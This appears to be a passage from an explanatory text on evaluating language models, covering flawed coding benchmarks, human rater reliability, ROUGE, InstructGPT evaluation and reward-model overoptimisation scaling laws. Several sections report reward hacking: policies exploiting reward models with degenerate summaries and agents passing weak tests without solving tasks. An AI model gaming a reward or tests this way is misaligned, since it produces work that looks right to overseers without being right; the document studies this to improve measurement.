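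Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model struggled with, this isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

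In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't include.

METR also looked for wrongly rejected code and found it in only one of 27 problems. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted every problem with a serious flaw, whether or not a given submission was correct, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept specific changes that had failed.

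OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory, so passing the tests doesn't always show that a model solved the problem. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. An agent trained on weak tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

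### Combining imperfect measures

Suppose a test suite passes 20% of bad changes and a reviewer also approves 20% of them. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad changes get past both, but if they miss the same changes, 20% do. A second measure is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, adding another word-matching score to ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, would help much less than asking someone to check the facts.

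Tests and code review seem to complement each other. In METR's 2025 study, faults in documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, although only four changes passed. The milestone questions in BASALT were a weaker check on the choice of winner, because the same judge answered the questions and chose the winner. A judge who mistook a natural waterfall for the agent's own could get both wrong, whereas a program that read the game state would not make that mistake.

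A measure can also lose its independence over time. If developers start training coding agents on a model's ratings of code quality, reviewers whose preferences match those ratings will no longer provide much of an outside check, so developers should keep at least one measure out of training.

Requiring an output to pass every check also has a drawback. If two independent checks each reject 10% of good work, together they reject 19%. Averaging the scores avoids this, but it lets an elegant picture make up for a missing waterfall. Examining the cases where the measures disagree is often more useful. When maintainers approve a change that fails the tests, someone should check the tests for errors. OpenAI found its faulty tests in a similar way, by asking engineers to find out why a strong model kept failing certain problems.

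## Human comparisons of Reddit summaries

No test suite can check whether a summary is good, so someone has to read it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used human comparisons as its main measure of success. Its policies summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). These summaries served as references, and a policy's win rate was the share of posts on which people preferred its summary to the reference.

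The task was to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the intended reward was the researchers' own opinion. In their view, a good summary faithfully conveys the post to someone who will never read it. They couldn't judge tens of thousands of pairs of summaries themselves, so they hired labelers to do it. This only works if the labelers judge as the researchers would, and labelers in an earlier OpenAI project had not done so.

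### The labelers who liked copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, they collected 60,000 human judgments of which of four summaries was best. Labelers then preferred the trained policy's summary to the reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

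The policies had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that had only learned to imitate the reference summaries. But labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method, using the first three sentences of the source, to the trained policy's summaries. They also preferred those three sentences to the reference summary on 97% of Reddit posts.

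OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed with the labelers, finding the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The instructions had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Checking whether a summary copies the source takes very little time, so a labeler in a hurry could pick the one that copied.

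The agreement rates also suggest that the labelers shared a rule of their own for judging summaries. With four summaries to choose from, two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. If the labelers had just applied the researchers' criteria less carefully, they should have agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, as they did on another task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story. However, the researchers labeled only 100 sets of outputs per task, so the 8-point gap between 46% and 38% is uncertain.

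Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of labelers that trained it. A high win rate from those labelers shows that the policy fits their judgements, which may not capture what the researchers care about.

### What changed in 2020

In 2019, labelers had to rate outputs during training, typically within about 30 minutes. By the time anyone noticed a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches, which left time to check the answers.

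The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so rushing earned them nothing extra. New labelers practiced on shared examples and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed those who performed worst. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might not have noticed once they knew the story.

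On pairs of summaries from one of the baseline models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). A labeler could therefore substitute for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. On the comparisons used for the main results, labelers agreed with researchers slightly less often, 73% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because chance agreement is 50% when there are only two summaries to choose from.

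On a subset of the data, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If everyone picked the better summary 83% of the time and made mistakes independently, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed figures are close to these, which suggests that most of the labelers' mistakes were not shared.

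But agreement can't reveal a mistake that labelers and researchers share. The researchers also trained and selected labelers for agreement, so the 77% is evidence that this process worked, not that independent readers reached the same view. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't determine what behaviour is desirable, and that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what is right.

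The new project also cast some doubt on the idea that the 2019 labelers had been lazy. The new labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. This time the researchers examined 143 of these comparisons, including 20 in which the labeler strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of the references in those 20 comparisons, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable, so some of the apparent laziness in 2019 may also have been a fair response to bad references. That explanation works less well for Reddit, where simple copying did poorly with the new labelers.

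### The results, and the effect of length

A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was trained on human feedback, and people preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references, and about 70% for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters trained on human feedback.

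Beating a reference summary is a modest achievement, because labelers gave only 23% of the references a perfect overall score, compared with 45% of the larger feedback policy's summaries. Win rates from different pools of raters also aren't comparable. The 2019 policy beat the Reddit references 96% of the time, yet the researchers considered its summaries fairly poor.

Length complicates the result further. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies came to write summaries close to the limit. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but a policy could also gain by padding. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

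log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × ln(length of A / length of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The researchers fitted the strengths and b to their comparisons, then set the two lengths equal, which makes the last term zero. For the larger feedback policy, this lowered the win rate from 70% to 65%. The log-odds fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length had contributed 0.23. If the policy's summaries were 20% longer than the references, b would be about 1.25.

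Length therefore explains less than half of the gain over the references. The correction assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, and it can't separate padding from useful detail. AlpacaEval later added a similar correction for its model judge.

Some of the length bias came from the reward model as well as the labelers. In another test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, a second group of people preferred the new version about 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher at about the same rate. When the edit made it shorter, the second group preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher about 65% of the time.

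### How precise is a win rate?

Suppose the 61% came from 500 comparisons, each by a different rater on a different post. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for a share p of n results:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 500) = 0.022

The policy's 61% win rate over 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 57% to 65%, so the policy is clearly better than the reference summaries. It is also clearly better than a policy that scored 43% on another 500 comparisons, since the 18-point difference has a standard error of only 3.1 points. It helps to check what error bars represent, because those in Stiennon and colleagues' graphs show one standard error, which makes them about half the width of a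 95% interval.

Small differences need far more data. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of comparisons needed to distinguish a win rate of 50% + δ from an even split:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 52% from 50% (δ = 0.02) takes about 6,600 comparisons, or about 4,900 for an 80% chance of detection. With 500 comparisons, the chance of detecting a true 52% is only about one in seven. Lee therefore warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. These counts exclude ties, so if raters call a draw on 30% of pairs, the evaluation needs about 9,400 pairs to get 6,600 usable comparisons.

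Many evaluations are much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019 used three workers to rate each of 100 items. This design reliably detects only large differences, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These formulas assume independent judgements. If ten people judge the same pair of summaries and one summary contains an obvious mistake, most of them will vote the same way, so their votes carry less information than ten votes on different posts. When each group has m judgements with correlation ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if the 500 comparisons were ten votes on each of 50 posts, with a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1.9 and the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.0 points, the same as with 263 independent comparisons.

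Having each rater make many comparisons has the same effect. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) points out that human annotators can differ systematically in which systems they prefer, and that ignoring such groupings leads to too many false positives. Suppose ten raters make 50 comparisons each, with a correlation of 0.05 within each rater's answers. The standard error rises to 4.0 points, and the interval widens to about 53% to 69%. Getting the standard error below 3.4 points would require more raters, because even thousands more comparisons from the same ten people would still depend on their tastes.

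Miller found that standard errors tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage. But Lee found almost no increase from repeated prompts in a large set of public votes, where users rarely submitted the same prompt.

Even a correct confidence interval for a win rate can leave out the variation between training runs. In 2019, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. With 1,024 posts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of posts is very unlikely to explain the result. Ziegler and colleagues note that results vary considerably between training runs, and they could rarely afford to repeat a run with human labels. A narrow interval also doesn't make a win rate valid, as the copying policy's 96% win rate had a standard error of only 0.6 points.

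### Overoptimisation measured with people

Stiennon and colleagues also used human comparisons to find out how far they could optimise a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies, each with a different KL coefficient β, to maximise the score from an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from the starting policy from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19. The most extreme policy reached about 250. For a summary of roughly 50 tokens, a divergence of 250 means that a typical token is about 150 times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

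Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references, which gave an actual win rate to check the reward model's prediction against. Because the researchers had shifted the reward model's scores so that references averaged zero, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a summary's score into its predicted chance of beating an average reference.

The actual win rate rose with light optimisation. As β fell further, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual one fell behind and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so policies with higher scores had lower win rates.

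The most extreme policy used much the same template for one post after another, and the reward model scored the resulting summaries highly. When a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. When another user complained about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair.

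Labelers could see that this text was bad. The same kind of curve would not have revealed the copying in 2019, because the 2019 labelers liked copied sentences.

A developer can use such a curve to choose β by training several policies and keeping the one that people like best. However, the measured win rate of the chosen policy will probably be too high. If five policies are equally good and each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest measured rate will be about 2.5 points above the true rate on average. Measuring the chosen policy's win rate again on a fresh set of comparisons would correct this bias.

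New comparisons can also help fix the reward model. Before training the final version, Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies with KL divergences of 9.4 and 19. As with Pong, feedback on the policy's new behaviour covered cases that the earlier data had missed. But every point on the curve requires human labour, so later researchers used a large reward model in place of the labelers to derive formulas for overoptimisation.

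### Why ROUGE stopped working

ROUGE measures word overlap between a summary and a reference, so it needs no human raters once the references exist. In its simplest form, it is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Suppose the reference for the bridge article is "The town council postponed its vote on the new bridge". The false summary "The town council held its vote on the new bridge" matches nine of the ten words and scores 0.9, while the true summary "Councillors put off deciding whether to build a bridge" matches only one and scores 0.1. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) also warns that a factually wrong summary can earn a high ROUGE score.

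Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE and labelers favoured the same summary when one policy had written both. They did the same for pairs of labelers and for the larger reward model:

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | Labeler and reward model | Labeler and ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation only | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation only | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
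| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

ROUGE weakly predicted which of the imitation models' summaries labelers would prefer, but did no better than chance on the feedback policy's summaries. Part of the drop reflects harder comparisons, since the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 20.8 points above chance to 10.4. If ROUGE's margin over chance had also halved, it would have agreed with the labelers about 53.5% of the time. The observed 49.9% is lower, but its standard error is 2.1 points, so the extra drop could be due to chance.

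A metric can weaken like this because training removes the differences it could detect. Suppose 10% of an early policy's summaries are off topic. In 18% of pairs, exactly one summary is off topic, and ROUGE gives the higher score to the summary people prefer in 90% of those pairs. In the other 82%, it does no better than chance. Its overall agreement with people's preferences is 0.18 × 90% + 0.82 × 50%, or 57%. Once the policy stops writing off-topic summaries, the agreement falls to 50%.

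Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *SQuALITY* (2022), a study of long-document summaries, automatic metrics correlated well with human ratings when the data mixed human-written and model-written summaries, but the correlation was close to zero among model-written summaries alone. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) also found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero for systems separated by the small score differences common in practice.

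Resembling a reference is not a clear sign of quality when people prefer a policy's summaries to the references 70% of the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one version of ROUGE and human ratings of relevance on one news dataset, but very low correlations on another dataset with poor references. ROUGE can therefore still be useful where the references are good and the systems differ a lot.

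ROUGE is a poor target for optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then repeated the test with their reward models. As the number of samples grew, human preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

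## InstructGPT and raters who took no part in training

OpenAI used its training labelers to judge InstructGPT and also hired a second group who had contributed nothing to training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

### The two groups of labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers, compare outputs and carry out the main evaluations. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, replied to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of about six out of seven for the replies.

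The held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers but took no screening test. They are a slightly better check because nobody had picked them for agreeing with the researchers.

The main evaluation used prompts from customers not represented in the training data. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

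Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report that the held-out group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 "at about the same rate" as the training labelers did. The held-out group's win rates appear only in a chart, and the 85% and 71% figures are not from that group.

Held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the training labelers. This is surprising because only the training labelers had passed a test of agreement. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the held-out group may have judged easier pairs, since agreement among the summary labelers depended heavily on how close the two summaries were.

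The researchers also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of labelers whose comparisons it had not been trained on. They split the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups' comparisons, and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group once. The reward models predicted the left-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time (±0.9 points), compared with 72.4% (±0.4 points) for labelers in their training set. An appendix swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.

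Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models' accuracy was 22.4 points above chance for the labelers they were trained on and 19.6 points above chance for new ones. Most of what they had learned therefore applied across labelers. But all of these labelers had passed the same screening. Most of the comparisons also involved outputs from models that had not yet been trained on a reward model, so the result is weak evidence about the strange outputs that heavy optimisation can produce. The win rates from held-out labelers are better evidence on that point because those labelers judged the finished policy's outputs.

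### What an evaluation can hold out

Evaluators can hold out several things besides people, and each rules out a different explanation for a high win rate:

| What is new in the evaluation | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The reward model memorised particular choices | The policy suits these labelers or these prompts |
| Prompts | The policy does well only on requests it has practised | The policy suits these labelers |
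| People | The policy exploits the quirks of individual labelers | The instructions, or habits most people share, favour the policy |
| Instructions and criteria | The policy wins by following one particular rulebook | Raters overlook the same errors under any rulebook |
| Time or expertise | The policy wins because raters couldn't check its answers | Experts share a blind spot, or disagree about what is good |

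The InstructGPT evaluation used new prompts as well as new raters. Many of the prompts came from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results didn't change significantly.

OpenAI also changed the criteria, from putting helpfulness first when labelers compared outputs for training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since this is what the researchers "really care about". A policy that had learned only to satisfy the training instructions should have done worse under the new criteria, so the high win rate is somewhat more impressive than it looks.

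However, the same researchers wrote both sets of instructions, so both groups' ratings probably reflect some of the researchers' preferences. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. New labelers given the same instruction would probably reward the hedging too.

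Neither group had much extra time or expertise. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. They could check these answers against the text, but they would have no such text for a question about a drug dose. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, so the win rates are least informative about answers that only an expert can judge.

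The labelers also had to guess what each customer wanted. A customer might have found an answer useless that both groups of labelers liked.

### Errors that new raters repeat

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters believe a statement because it sounds confident, an error that new raters might well repeat.

They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some of the answers authoritative and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The experiment covered 1,500 answers. To estimate the true error rates, the authors carefully checked a subset of 300 for each type of error themselves. These are the shares of answers with an error, leaving out answers in which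 the model refused the request:

| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Misrepresents the request, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, reporting the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which had the most by the authors' count. Another thousand crowdworkers would probably have made the same mistake. The authors acknowledge that their labels are not a neutral standard either, but the gaps are large.

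Crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. Few people could check a whole answer in that time.

In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's overall rating much more than a factual error did. The crowdworkers' judgments of factual errors were still fairly reliable, with an agreement score of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

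Overall quality ratings also correlated positively with assertiveness (0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, but a reward model fitted to these ratings could easily learn to reward the tone. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. This is only weak evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models differ in many other ways.

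Raters may also forgive an error if the rest of the answer is sound. Suppose a summary of the bridge article has four accurate sentences and a fifth that reports an invented vote. The usual strict rule counts the summary as unfaithful because one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to judge summaries sentence by sentence on four widely used benchmarks. The existing human verdicts matched the average of the sentence scores better than they matched the strict rule, and a manual review found real errors in a substantial fraction of the summaries that people had accepted. Asking raters about each sentence separately would probably help more than asking new raters the same question.

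### Choice blindness

Some evaluators ask raters to explain their choices, as the BASALT organisers did. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such explanations. It adapts a psychology experiment in which people chose between two faces and usually failed to notice when the experimenter gave them the one they had rejected.

Fifty online workers each chose the better of two AI answers in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. The workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swapped answers, and 39 of them missed all four. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

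The original choices weren't necessarily random. The second page never showed the two answers side by side, and some justifications fitted the answer the worker had actually chosen. 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, and some may have noticed one without objecting. But the justifications for swapped answers were as long as those for unswapped answers and took about as much time to write, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a firm reason for the choice.

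Wu also told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Four models accepted it significantly more often if they had first given their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another test, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model then switched 91% of the time. These models are no longer the newest, but the result is a reason to test a model judge for stability before using it in place of people.

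Raters' unstable choices can damage a reward model in ways the usual accuracy test misses. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one. Reversing labels on the closest pairs, where raters are probably least consistent, did far more harm than reversing the same number on the clearest pairs.

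The 91% figure does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because the experimenter made the swaps, and ordinary labeling has no such step.

### Disagreement without error

Two careful raters can also disagree without either being wrong. In an October 2026 column for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline.

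Better instructions would settle the matter here. But if reviewers split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try to fix the product first, they disagree about what the company should do. Tallam argues that the company has to decide this itself rather than rely on a majority vote among contractors.

InstructGPT's training labelers disagreed about 27% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues point out that several labels per comparison would have shown where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, for example, a developer might want to give that group's labelers more weight. The labelers who answered a survey were mostly under 35 and came mainly from Southeast Asia or the United States, and over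 96% of the training data was in English. A second group from the same vendors is therefore a weak test of whether other people would like the policy.

A 60% win rate can arise in very different situations. Everyone might find the two policies nearly equal and lean slightly towards one, or 60% of people might strongly prefer the first policy and 40% the second, in which case a developer might do better to offer both. If each person votes once on a single pair, the win rate is 60% in either case, however many people vote. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to follow the same people across many pairs, or ask them again.

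### How many raters per item?

An evaluator with a budget for 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or 20 people rate each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared such splits using simulations based on real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two models, one deliberately worse than the other, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart reliably.

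The best split depends on what the evaluator measures. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model's answers imply 90%. If the measure is agreement with the majority, the model is right. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages, gives it an error of 0.3. These are the smallest budgets that worked for each measure, with the best number of raters:

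| Dataset | Agreement with the majority | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well. More raters per item help when the evaluator wants to know how opinion is divided. A plain win rate is closer to the majority measure, for which one rater per item usually worked best, so their conclusion doesn't conflict with the advice to spread a fixed number of comparisons over many different Reddit posts.

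The extreme splits in the table would be hard to use. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, and eight prompts couldn't represent what people ask an assistant to do. Pandita and colleagues also couldn't afford to check their recommendations on newly collected ratings. They studied categories such as "toxic" instead of choices between two answers.

Their simulations also treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, although a strict rater tends to be strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for such habits. On the chatbot-safety data, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure of error.

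## Experiments where a large reward model stands in for human raters

When Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimisation in Reddit summaries, every point on their curve required new human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more points to fit a formula, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) they replaced the human raters with a large reward model. Treating its scores as the true reward, they could evaluate ordinary written answers at any stage of optimisation, as experimenters do with a hidden game score.

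### A gold reward model and its proxies

Researchers call the stand-in a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and kept it fixed. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set 10% of them aside for testing.
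3. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from the comparisons. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. The researchers optimised a policy against one of the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored its answers with the gold model.

The proxy's score serves as the training reward, and the gold score replaces the human rating. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

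### Two curves for the gold score

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Increasing a makes the gold score rise faster, and increasing b makes it start falling sooner. Both values depend on the proxy, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method.

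For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = a/(2b) = 5, then falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and zero at d = 10. The peak is at a KL divergence of 25, and at 100 the policy is no better than before optimisation.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Drawing 1,000 answers per prompt gives a divergence of 5.9, and 60,000 gives 10. The peak in this example is at 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so nobody would see it in practice. If b were 0.2, the peak would be at 6.25, or about 1,400 answers.

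Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers, each half the time. Picking the better answer from any number of draws can at most double its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of draws. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, so it should suit long answers better than one-word ones.

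Gao and colleagues chose the formula for their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 20. Lowering b to 0.3 moves it to 106, so a developer with a modest error in b could stop training far from the peak. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

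Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average. The proxy overestimates the improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers still raises the gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

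A similar curve appears when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preferences, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to three such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d did too, so the results support the rise and fall of the gold score more firmly than the exact formula. When the researchers allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, it often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

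### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in gold score.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

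A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only these two policy sizes.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence but didn't change the gold score. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

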